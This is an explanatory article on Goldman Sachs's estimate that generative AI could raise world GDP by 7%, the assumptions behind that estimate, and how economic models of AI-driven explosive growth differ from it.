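# Goldman Sachs's 7% AI estimate and forecasts of explosive growth

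## How Goldman Sachs arrived at 7%

In March 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could eventually raise annual global gross domestic product (GDP) by 7%. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and the world total is also called gross world product (GWP). Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and researchers at the institute Epoch AI have argued that AI could have a far larger effect, raising the growth of world output to 30% a year or more. Davidson calls growth above that rate "explosive growth".

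Goldman's 7% is a rise in the level of annual output. The world economy produced roughly $100 trillion a year at the time, so the full gain would be worth almost $7 trillion a year. Spread over ten years, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, whereas an economy that grew by 7% every year would nearly double in that time. (A percentage point, or pp, measures the difference between two rates. Growth that rises from 1.5% to 3%, for example, rises by 1.5pp.) In a one-time gain, or level effect, output ends up permanently higher but growth returns to its old rate.

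Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who work on the team of Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, did the analysis. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published it on 26 March 2023 as *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. The paper estimates how much AI could add to GDP if it lives up to its promise and businesses adopt it widely. The calculation starts with individual work tasks, then moves to whole jobs, labor productivity (output per hour worked) and finally GDP.

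### Which tasks count as exposed

Hatzius and colleagues used O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations and sorts work into 39 activities. After reviewing the literature on likely uses of generative AI, they picked 13 of the 39 as open to automation. Nearly all of the 13 consist of handling information, such as looking things up, analyzing data, keeping records, scheduling, and checking documents against rules.

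O*NET also grades the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7, and the economists assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4. In administrative work, that includes filling in a small business's tax forms (level 4) but not serving as benefits director of a large computer sales firm (level 6). In compliance work, it includes assessing a complicated insurance claim (level 4) but not ruling on a complicated motion in court (level 6). The cut-off was a judgment about AI in early 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

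The economists then estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could take over by averaging across its essential tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones. They ruled out automation in occupations where people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor. In this kind of study, a task is "exposed" if the researchers judge that AI could do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it.

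About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work. Weighted by the number of people in each occupation, the exposed share of all US work was 25%. The share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work, 6% in construction and 4% in maintenance and repair. A similar estimate from European data was nearly the same overall.

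For the rest of the world, Hatzius and colleagues adjusted the US and European results for each country's mix of industries. They also assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies, an assumption they describe as conservative. That brought the exposed share of work worldwide down to 18%, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

The 25% share for the United States depends on these choices. When the economists tested some of them, the share fell to 14% if AI could do only the easiest tasks and rose to 35% if AI combined with robots could also automate physical work. Other researchers' estimates in the same comparison ranged from 23% to 47%, and the higher ones often included robotics and related technologies.

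### From exposed tasks to 1.5 points a year

To estimate how exposure to AI would affect productivity, the economists sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could do. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7% of US employment. They assumed it would assist workers in jobs where it could do between 10% and 49%, which make up another 63%. The remaining 30% of workers would see little effect.

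The boost to productivity has three parts. Employers save the labor of the 7% of workers AI replaces. Most of those workers find new jobs, where they are only slightly less productive than before. And the workers AI assists get more done.

Hatzius and colleagues based the size of that last effect on five academic studies of firms that had already adopted AI. The estimated gains in annual growth of output per worker ranged from 1.7pp to 6.8pp, with a median of 2.6pp. Spread over ten years, the three parts together would raise US labor productivity growth by about 1.5pp a year. That would double the recent growth rate of about 1.5% a year, roughly as happened in the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, and the economists gave no date for that.

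Most of the 1.5pp comes from the firm studies. When the economists assumed that AI would assist workers but replace none, the boost was still 1.2pp. These studies are weak evidence for the estimate because they cover earlier kinds of AI in firms that chose to adopt early, and Hatzius and colleagues say that the results are hard to extrapolate to generative AI. The estimate could be too high or too low.

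The re-employment of displaced workers has more historical support, though the record is mixed. The economist David Autor and his coauthors found that 60% of today's US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and Goldman's team infers from this that new occupations account for over 85% of job growth since 1940. But the team also cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which shows that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles. On that evidence, the team accepts that AI could reduce demand for labor in the near term.

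Other assumptions give very different boosts. The table lists the team's published US scenarios. The last column compounds each annual boost over its adoption period.

| Scenario | Boost to annual US productivity growth | Years of adoption | Total gain in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (difficulty 2) | 0.3pp | 10 | 3% |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 0.8pp | 10 | 8% |
| Very slow adoption | 0.5pp | 30 | 16% |
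| Slow adoption | 0.7pp | 20 | 15% |
| AI replaces no workers | 1.2–1.3pp | 10 | 13–14% |
| Central scenario (difficulty 4) | 1.5pp | 10 | 16% |
| AI replaces many more workers | 2.4pp | 10 | 27% |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 2.4pp | 10 | 27% |
| Much more powerful AI (difficulty 6) | 2.9pp | 10 | 33% |

Hatzius and colleagues summarize this as a range of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points a year. Slower adoption lowers the annual figure but hardly changes the final level of productivity, because the same gain is spread over 20 or 30 years. Replacing more workers raises the boost because, in the model, most of them find work producing something else.

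The estimate depends most on how capable AI is assumed to be. Raising the maximum difficulty of tasks AI can do from 4 to 6 increases the exposed share of US work only from 25% to 27%, yet it nearly doubles the productivity boost. The economists do not explain why, but perhaps the harder tasks push many more jobs over the 50% line and into the group that AI replaces.

### The gap between 1.4 points and 7%

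To estimate the global effect, the team extended the US result to the other countries it covers, assuming that differences in industry mix explain most of the differences in productivity gains. The average boost, weighted by the size of each economy, was 1.4pp a year for ten years. The team then converted this into a 7% rise in annual global GDP.

The 7% estimate is inconsistent with a boost of 1.4pp a year, which would compound over ten years to a gain of about 15% (1.014¹⁰ ≈ 1.149). A 7% gain over the same period would need only about 0.7pp a year. The report does not explain the difference. Neither does *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, Goldman Sachs' public summary, which gives the 7% and a 1.5pp boost to productivity growth in the same sentence.

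Country coverage does not explain the difference. The 1.4pp applies to the countries that Goldman's economists follow, but even if the rest of the world gained nothing, those countries would have to produce less than half of world output to account for the 7%. They include the United States, the euro area, China and Japan, which together produce more than half.

Capital is a more likely explanation. When workers can get more done, output rises in full proportion only if businesses also add equipment and buildings to match. Briggs made this step explicit for the United States in an article in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman report on whether spending on AI will pay off. He estimated that widespread adoption would raise US labor productivity and GDP by as much as 15% cumulatively, provided that the capital stock grows in step. To find the gain before capital adjusts, he multiplied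 the 15% by labor's share of output, 62%, and got 9.2%. This is the gain in total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labor and capital combined.

The same multiplication applied to the global figure also gives about 9%, which accounts for most of the gap. The result would be 7% only if labor's share of world output were about 47%.

Goldman's economists had by then restated the global number. Cabral (2023), in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*, reported on their October 2023 update, which put the long-run boost to world GDP at 10% to 15% if workers find new jobs and the capital stock rises to match. He also gave the earlier estimate as a range, of 7% to 13%. If so, the 7% was the bottom of a range whose top the March report did not give. The condition about capital again suggests where the difference comes from, but the step from 1.4pp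 to 7% is still unexplained.

Goldman has tended to use the larger number in its more recent statements. Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* quotes a Goldman estimate that generative AI will raise the level of labor productivity in developed economies by around 15% when fully adopted. That figure follows from the method and is about twice the 7% estimate.

### What Goldman actually forecasts

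Everything so far concerns what AI could do if widely adopted. Goldman's baseline forecast, by contrast, is the growth path its economists actually predict. (They also call the central scenario in the table above "baseline", but it is not this forecast.) In March 2023, Hatzius and colleagues left AI out of the forecast because they thought its abilities and the pace of adoption were too uncertain.

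In October 2023, Goldman Sachs added a small boost from AI to its long-term growth forecasts (Anstey, 2023, *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost*). It expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, when total growth would be 2.3%. By 2034, AI would also add 0.3 points in the euro area, bringing growth there to 1.4%, and 0.2 points in China, bringing growth to 3.2%. In Japan, it would add 0.3 points by 2033, bringing growth to 0.9%.

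The 0.4pp figure is smaller than the central scenario's 1.5pp partly because Goldman Sachs expected broad adoption in the United States to speed up only in the second half of the 2020s, and later elsewhere. Briggs and Kodnani also made two deductions from the full effect. Their forecasts already assumed a normal amount of technological progress, much of it from computing, so adding all of AI's contribution would count some of that progress twice. They also expected productivity growth from other sources to slow, as it tends to do when countries develop, so part of AI's contribution would only offset that slowdown.

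Goldman's published growth path includes large deductions for effects that offset AI's contribution. In his 2024 article in Nathan and Grimberg, Briggs calculated that the 0.4pp corresponds to a 6.1% increase in US GDP by 2034 before those deductions, compared with the 0.9% over ten years that the economist Acemoglu expected. After the deductions, GDP would be about 2% higher in 2034 if the boost to growth rises steadily from 0.1pp in 2027 to 0.4pp that year.

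Goldman's economists kept this forecast for some time. In a 2024 interview, *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Briggs said a year of data had given him no reason to change it, since it assumed no boost before 2027. About 5% of companies were using generative AI in regular production, far below the 50% at which the productivity boom is supposed to begin.

The next revision barely changed the forecast. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts US potential growth, the rate that the workforce and its productivity can sustain, at 2.1% a year for 2025 to 2029 and 2.3% in the early 2030s. Productivity growth accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the first figure and 1.9 of the second. Manuel Abecasis, the economist behind the forecast, named two main upside risks but included neither in it. They were faster adoption of AI and artificial general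 intelligence, meaning AI that could make human input redundant in knowledge work.

The National's *Goldman's chief economist optimistic about AI impact on growth* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Goldman had raised its long-term forecast for GDP growth to 2.5%, from 1.75% before the pandemic, and credits the change to expectations about AI. AI can hardly explain the whole increase, because Goldman had already estimated in October 2025 that US potential growth was about 2.4% after 2019, up from 1.8% before the pandemic. That rise came partly from high immigration and partly from productivity gains that Abecasis thought it was too early to attribute entirely to AI.

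Hatzius has not changed his 2023 estimate of AI's potential, although the team set the difficulty ceiling behind it by the standards of early that year. In Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026), recorded in March, he repeated the estimate of a boost of 1.5pp a year over a decade for the United States, with similar numbers for other economies. He gave the same figure in June, at the event that The National covered, and described the decade as a "transition period".

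He also still expects displaced workers to find other jobs. In Goldman Sachs Asset Management's recording, he said that AI could eliminate one or two million US jobs a year, perhaps more, in an economy that creates 25 to 35 million new ones annually. In Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), published in September, his best guess was that the unemployment rate in ten years would be close to the current 4.1%.

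## Why Goldman's assumptions give a one-time gain

A one-time gain like Goldman's differs from a lasting acceleration (a growth effect), in which the growth rate stays higher or keeps rising. The two can look identical for the first ten years.

If a workforce stays the same size and its productivity grows by 1.5% a year, output also grows by 1.5% a year. Goldman's central scenario adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, which leaves output about 16% above its old path (1.03¹⁰ ÷ 1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). Growth then returns to 1.5%, and output stays 16% above the old path. If growth stayed at 3% instead, the gap would widen to 34% after 20 years and 55% after 30. Growth of 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, would multiply output by about 138 in the first decade.

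| Growth path | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% throughout | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| 3% for ten years, then 1.5% (one-time gain) | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| 3% throughout (lasting acceleration) | 1.34 | 1.81 | 2.43 |
| 30% throughout (explosive growth) | 138 | 19,000 | 2.6 million |

Goldman's economists describe their estimate as a one-time gain. In a Goldman Sachs podcast of June 2026, Briggs spoke of a 15% increase in productivity once businesses have fully adopted AI. He used the same figure that October, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

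### What each assumption rules out

In each scenario, Hatzius and colleagues set a maximum difficulty for the tasks AI can do and keep it fixed for all ten years. The maximum is lower in their scenarios for weaker AI and higher in those for stronger AI. In the "much more powerful AI" case, AI can study international tax law or analyze the cost of care at every US hospital, but output is still only about a third higher after ten years. To keep growth high after that, AI would have to keep taking over new kinds of work.

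Automating a task also saves labor only once. Suppose a clerk spends two hours of an eight-hour day on paperwork, and AI takes it over. The clerk can now do a third more of everything else (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33) and can keep that up every day. But daily output rises only when the change happens, and the next year there is no paperwork left to automate. The same is roughly true of an economy in which AI does a quarter of the work. If production still needs the other three quarters in the same proportions, output can rise by at most a third, however cheap the AI becomes.

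The economists left out physical and outdoor work, so their estimate includes no gain from cheap robots. They estimated how much more work AI and robots could do together, but gave no productivity figure for that case. The omission could matter a great deal. On the June 2026 podcast, Acemoglu estimated that physical tasks make up about half of all US work and called the combination of AI and robotics the biggest wildcard in the outlook for jobs.

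In Goldman's calculation, a fixed number of people produce the extra output. Businesses add equipment, but only until each worker has enough. Models of explosive growth depend on counting AI systems as additional workers. Businesses could then reinvest their earnings in more AI systems, and output could keep growing without more people.

The calculation also leaves out any effect AI might have on the pace of research. Hatzius and colleagues estimate that AI could do 36% of the work in the life, physical and social sciences and 37% in architecture and engineering, but they treat the time this frees like time saved in any other job. They count the extra work a chemist gets done when AI saves her a third of her week, but not the growth that would come from making discoveries sooner.

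Finally, the economists took the timing of the boost, but not its size, from the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Both booms began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it, and the economists start their ten-year window at the same point. The window leaves out any effect that builds up later.

### What Goldman argues for and what it leaves out

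Goldman's economists have explained some of these choices. They left out physical work because they were studying generative AI and thought physical tasks were less likely to be automated in the near term. They expect displaced workers to find jobs because workers have done so after earlier waves of technology.

Briggs still relies on that record. On the June 2026 podcast, he applied the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses to the 15% uplift and estimated that AI would displace 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. He said US employers create about 30 million jobs a year, so a 5% faster pace would be more than enough to absorb the displaced workers. But 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years, which is just enough. The new jobs would also have to be ones that AI cannot do.

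They have also defended the limit on AI's abilities. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, a summary of the October 2023 forecast, quotes Briggs and Kodnani as calling the more extreme predictions "very premature", given the known limitations of AI models at the time. In Nathan and Grimberg's 2024 publication, Briggs said that larger estimates were possible but generally assumed advances well beyond the best existing models. This argument is reasonable for a particular generation of AI, but it has to be made again as models improve, and the 15% figure has stayed the same through three years of improvement.

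Goldman's economists offer no comparable argument for leaving out additional AI workers or faster research. Their method includes neither effect because it measures how much of today's work AI could take over. In the October 2023 summary, they mention observers who expect AI to innovate beyond human ability, but they answer only that such predictions are premature. That is a reason to leave the effect out of a forecast, but it does not show that the effect would be small.

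### Electricity and the "paradigm shift"

In March 2023, Goldman's economists compared the likely boost from AI to the one that followed the electric motor. That October, they seemed to reject the comparison. Anstey, who covered the October forecast for Bloomberg, wrote that the team considered AI far from a "paradigm-shifting" phenomenon like the industrial revolution or the adoption of electricity.

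Only "paradigm-shifting" is in quotation marks in Cabral's article, and the direct quotations from Goldman are milder. He quotes the economists as saying that a new regime of productivity growth is "possible but premature to forecast", which is a weaker claim than saying that AI is far from a paradigm shift.

In their March comparison, the economists had in mind a boom of about ten years. In October, they were discussing structural breaks, after which productivity grows faster for an extended period. Anstey reports that they counted only three such breaks since the 1500s. But they used electricity as an example of both, so even if AI resembles electricity, the comparison does not settle whether its effect would end after ten years.

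The October argument draws on research that finds productivity growing by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, with occasional increases in that amount. The description fits Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), which finds breaks in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Suppose that total factor productivity starts at 100 and rises by 1 a year. Growth is 1% at first but only 0.5% by the time the index reaches 200. A break that doubles the yearly increase to 2 would return growth to 1%, after which it would start to fall again. In this model, growth rates eventually approach zero, so even another break would not raise them permanently.

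According to the blog The Roots of Progress, Philippon's evidence is compelling for the 20th century but not for longer periods, over which the best GDP estimates show faster-than-exponential growth. Philippon explains the earlier speed-up with his breaks, but his model describes them only after the fact and can't be used to predict whether AI will cause the next one.

### The case for relying on history

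There are still good reasons to start from the historical record. The electric motor and the personal computer are the obvious precedents for a technology that most businesses can use, and the computer boom faded. *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) points out that US productivity growth picked up in the 1990s and slowed again in the early 2000s. Structural breaks are also rare. Three in about five centuries would put the chance of one starting in a given decade at roughly 6%, although three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

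Businesses also take time to reorganize around a new technology. Baily and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend on new processes and skills, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, said on Goldman's June 2026 podcast that before AI can take over a task, a business has to give it the right information and find that using it is worth the cost. He therefore expects adoption to take much longer than the growth of AI's abilities.

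The historical record is a better guide to how long a technology's effect is delayed than to how large it eventually becomes. Even the delay could be shorter for generative AI. Baily and colleagues suggest it could spread faster than earlier technologies because it is software delivered over the existing internet and people can use it in ordinary language. The evidence on size comes from only two booms, and people did the work of improving the technology in both, so we can't infer from them what would happen if AI took over part of that work.

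### Acemoglu's much lower figure

Most economists who have made similar estimates expect less from AI than Goldman does. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 forecasts of AI's annual boost to growth. Nine are below Goldman's 1.5pp and four are above it, though some are for total factor productivity and others for labor productivity or GDP. The Bank for International Settlements, which made one of the higher forecasts, took its starting assumption partly from Goldman, so its forecast is not independent support.

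Acemoglu's figure, 0.07pp a year, is the lowest on the list. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy depends on the share of tasks affected and the average saving on each. He explained the numbers in a 2024 interview for Nathan and Grimberg's report. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and he assumes businesses will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying this by average labor savings of 27% gives about 1.2%. Since labor is only part of the cost of production, total factor productivity rises by no more than about 0.7% over the decade. He lowers this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder to learn.

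In the 2024 article, Briggs compared that 0.53% with Goldman's equivalent figure of 9.2%. By his accounting, about half of the 8.7-point gap arises because Acemoglu counts only tasks that are cost-effective to automate. Another 2.4 points come from displaced workers moving to new jobs and from new kinds of work, which Acemoglu leaves out. Most of the rest comes from Briggs's larger estimates of how much AI saves on each task and how much more AI-assisted workers will produce.

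Briggs concedes that automating many exposed tasks does not pay today and may not within ten years. He expects it to pay eventually, because full automation could save several thousand dollars per worker per year and new technologies tend to get cheaper. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Acemoglu's ten years start now, while Goldman's start when half of businesses have adopted AI, so they could both be right. Acemoglu's 23% is also uncertain, because it comes from a study of computer vision rather than the language models that prompted the debate.

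The disagreement about new work is harder to resolve. Briggs cites the long record of new occupations, while Acemoglu replies that such benefits are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies companies choose to build. Acemoglu was still cautious in June 2026, when he told Goldman's podcast that he expected net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years. He said few employers had reliable AI applications that were easy to use.

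Both estimates are of one-time gains. Unlike Goldman's economists, Acemoglu gives a specific reason for leaving out research. In the 2024 interview, he said that AI could fundamentally change scientific discovery, but that few if any such changes would come within ten years. He was open to a revolution in science over 20 to 30 years, with people still in charge.

### Adding a lasting boost to growth

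Baily and colleagues call Goldman's 7% estimate reasonable but add the effect on innovation that it leaves out. They first calculate a one-time gain. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and their work makes up 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. But these workers also invent things and put inventions to use. If AI makes them better at that too, productivity will grow faster for as long as the improvement lasts.

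They illustrate the difference over 20 years, starting from productivity growth of 1.5% a year. With the 18% gain alone, output ends up about 59% above its starting level, compared with 35% without AI. If faster innovation also raises annual growth by a percentage point, output nearly doubles, and the gap keeps widening after that.

The extra percentage point is an illustration, and it is larger than their own reasoning supports. They assume that growth rises in proportion to the productivity of the people behind it, so a 20% improvement would raise growth from 2% to 2.4%. By that rule, the 30% improvement they assume elsewhere would add only 0.45 percentage points to growth of 1.5%. Adding a full point would take an improvement of about 67%.

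Even with the full percentage point, growth would settle at 2.5% a year, far below 30%. Baily and colleagues mention that the growth rate could keep rising if people used AI to improve AI itself, but they don't quantify this.

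## How forecasts of explosive growth are derived

Forecasts of explosive growth start from a much stronger assumption than Goldman's, that AI will be able to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Davidson made the argument in 2021 in a long study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. His threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, at which the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold but measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so recovery from a disaster does not count.

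The argument assumes that investment can increase the supply of labor by adding AI workers, that the tasks AI cannot do will not hold back the rest of the economy too much, and that AI will take over research. Some models produce very fast growth without the third assumption.

### Davidson's reading of history

Ten thousand years ago, by rough estimates, world output took about 3,000 years to double. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson attributes much of this acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas, such as better farming methods, fed more people, who then had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop. Growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady since 1900. AI could restore the loop if extra output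 paid for more AI systems and those systems produced ideas as people do.

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model to 12,000 years of data and extended the trend. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson rejects the model as a forecast because it assumes that more output still leads to more people.

The history is also in dispute. Most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, and the early data are too poor to settle the matter. Davidson cites a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that developed in isolation, which found that the larger a region's population was in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was by 1500, as the feedback loop would imply. But Roodman's model, which relies on the same loop, can't easily explain why growth was so fast around the industrial revolution.

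In his review of the study, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones objected to the idea that one tenfold rise in the growth rate makes another plausible. The ratio depends on how slow ancient growth was, and is infinite if ancient growth was zero. In his view, history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakens the argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. His reply is a fair reason not to rule out explosive growth, but the case for expecting it has to come from how AI would change production.

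### Premise 1: AI makes labor an accumulable input

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because businesses can reinvest their earnings in them. Workers are not, which limits how much machines can add to growth. In Davidson's example, a billion new laptops would raise output if they went to the people who needed them most. After ten billion, another billion would add very little, because there would be too few people to use them. AI systems that could do a person's work on a laptop would remove that limit.

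Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind. In the simplest case, machines can do all the work and doubling them doubles output. Growth is then:

growth rate = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation rate

Suppose people save 30% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital is worth three years' output. A dollar of capital then produces about 33 cents of output a year, and growth is 0.30 × 0.33 − 0.05, or 5%. For growth to reach 30%, a dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.17 of output a year (0.30 × 1.17 − 0.05 ≈ 0.30).

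Even with full automation, explosive growth therefore requires AI workers to be cheap compared with what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the maximum cost using a model in which technology does not improve and savings pay for both ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% if an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. The limit is about $15,000 at a saving rate of 20%, and about $27,000 at 30%.

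They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000. They take their best guess of the computation a human brain performs, 10¹⁵ operations a second, and price it at the cost of AI hardware. This assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency. The calculation also puts depreciation far below 30% a year, which is generous if businesses replace their chips every few years, but it allows for no further fall in hardware prices. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investing and getting new AI workers would lower growth only slightly.

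Land, energy and minerals would still be scarce, however many AI workers businesses built. Trammell and Korinek examine a case in which owners of such fixed inputs receive 5% of all income, slightly more than they do now. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times without automation. Technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year, and progress of 1.5% would produce growth of 30%.

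That result holds only if the share stays at 5%. If the economy could not find substitutes for scarce resources, their share would rise toward 100% and growth would eventually stall. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future. They point out, for example, that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight.

### Premise 2: Bottlenecks are weak

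If AI can do most tasks but not all, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck. As automated tasks become cheap, they make up a smaller share of the economy, and total output depends increasingly on the remaining tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

Jones considers it the main obstacle to explosive growth. In 2018, an Illinois farmer with one combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because its products became cheap. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth. Automating a task also may not help people get more of what they want. For example, self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster.

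Epoch AI built a model of the world economy, called GATE, that includes such bottlenecks. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, combines all the tasks in the economy into one total labor input, T:

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI perform. The parameter ρ is below zero, and the lower it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. AI adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can do. The number of digital workers on each task is the computing power devoted to that task divided by the computing power needed to match one person. Part of the economy's output pays for more chips and better AI, which increases both the number of digital workers and the share of tasks they can do.

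In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in this model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With 40% of tasks automated, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the 20th century.

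Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's near-term numbers. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding the first two frictions lowers initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, and they could not identify the main reason for the remaining gap. Because its investment figures are so far from actual investment, the model is a poor guide to when fast growth would happen, but it can still show which assumptions produce it.

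From a similar share of automated work, GATE produces more than ten times as much growth as Goldman's central scenario adds.

| | Goldman's central scenario | *GATE*, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work automated | 25%, fixed for ten years | 30% at this point, and rising |
| Growth | 1.5pp a year above the old rate | Above 20% a year in total |
| Amount of AI labor | Replaces or assists existing workers | Grows with computing power |
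| Displaced workers | Most find slightly less productive jobs | All move at once to tasks AI cannot do |
| Investment in AI | Not modeled | 24% of world output at the start |

Part of the difference comes from how GATE treats an automated task. In Goldman's calculation, AI mainly saves the time people now spend on it. In GATE, digital workers can do far more of the task than people ever did, and the extra work partly makes up for the scarcity of other tasks. The possible gain is therefore larger than the one-third limit that applies when tasks are needed in fixed proportions. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, unlimited AI labor in a quarter of tasks would roughly double the total labor input, and in 30% of tasks it would multiply it by 2.5. (The formula is (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1), where f is the automated share and displaced workers spread out over the other tasks.)

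Even so, these are one-time gains. Growth of 20% a year would multiply output by 2.5 in five years and use up the gain from automating 30% of tasks. Growth in GATE stays high because AI keeps automating the remaining tasks, while Goldman's economists hold the automated share fixed. The speed of automation therefore matters more than the share automated at any one moment. GATE's assumptions about speed are optimistic, because it leaves out the time businesses take to adopt AI and the robots needed for physical work.

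The value of ρ matters too. Jones told Davidson that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used a ρ of −0.5, which he understood to be standard, and got a fourfold increase even if workers did not switch tasks (0.5^(1/−0.5) = 4). He argued that growth could be very fast until the economy reached that level. Jones did not give his value, but in Davidson's formula a 50% gain implies a ρ of about −1.7, which means much stronger bottlenecks.

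### Premise 3: AI automates research

GATE does not include AI that automates research. Adding it could make the growth rate keep rising. Suppose technology, A, grows at the rate S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the amount of research effort. A higher λ means extra effort speeds up progress more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as technology advances.

S grows slowly while people do the research. If AI does it, better technology can also increase the number of AI researchers. When S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is less than β. If λ exceeds β by 0.3, for example, each doubling of technology would raise its growth rate by 23%.

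This condition does not hold for the US economy as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that λ/β is only about 0.32. But better technology also raises output, which pays for more machines, AI workers and research. Suppose output equals A × K^b, where K includes machines and AI workers. Growth then accelerates if λ/β + b is greater than 1, so b only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling K has to raise output by more than 60%. This is a modest requirement if AI can do all the work, because a second copy of every factory and its workers should come close to doubling output.

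*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to an economy where progress in one field of research helps others and AI automates only some tasks. The paper defines growth as explosive if its rate keeps rising, whether or not it has reached 30%. This requires the combined feedback through technology and higher output to outweigh the diminishing returns to research. Checking whether it does requires knowing labor's share of income, the rate at which returns diminish in each field, and the share of tasks automated in each sector.

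*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that growth would keep accelerating if AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector, and that 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly. In the paper's simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years. Infinite output is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as very rapid acceleration until something outside the model stops it.

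Goldman's 25% is well above the 13% threshold, but that threshold assumes no bottlenecks. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that as AI workers become abundant, each one adds less to output and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. They add that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to show dramatic growth.

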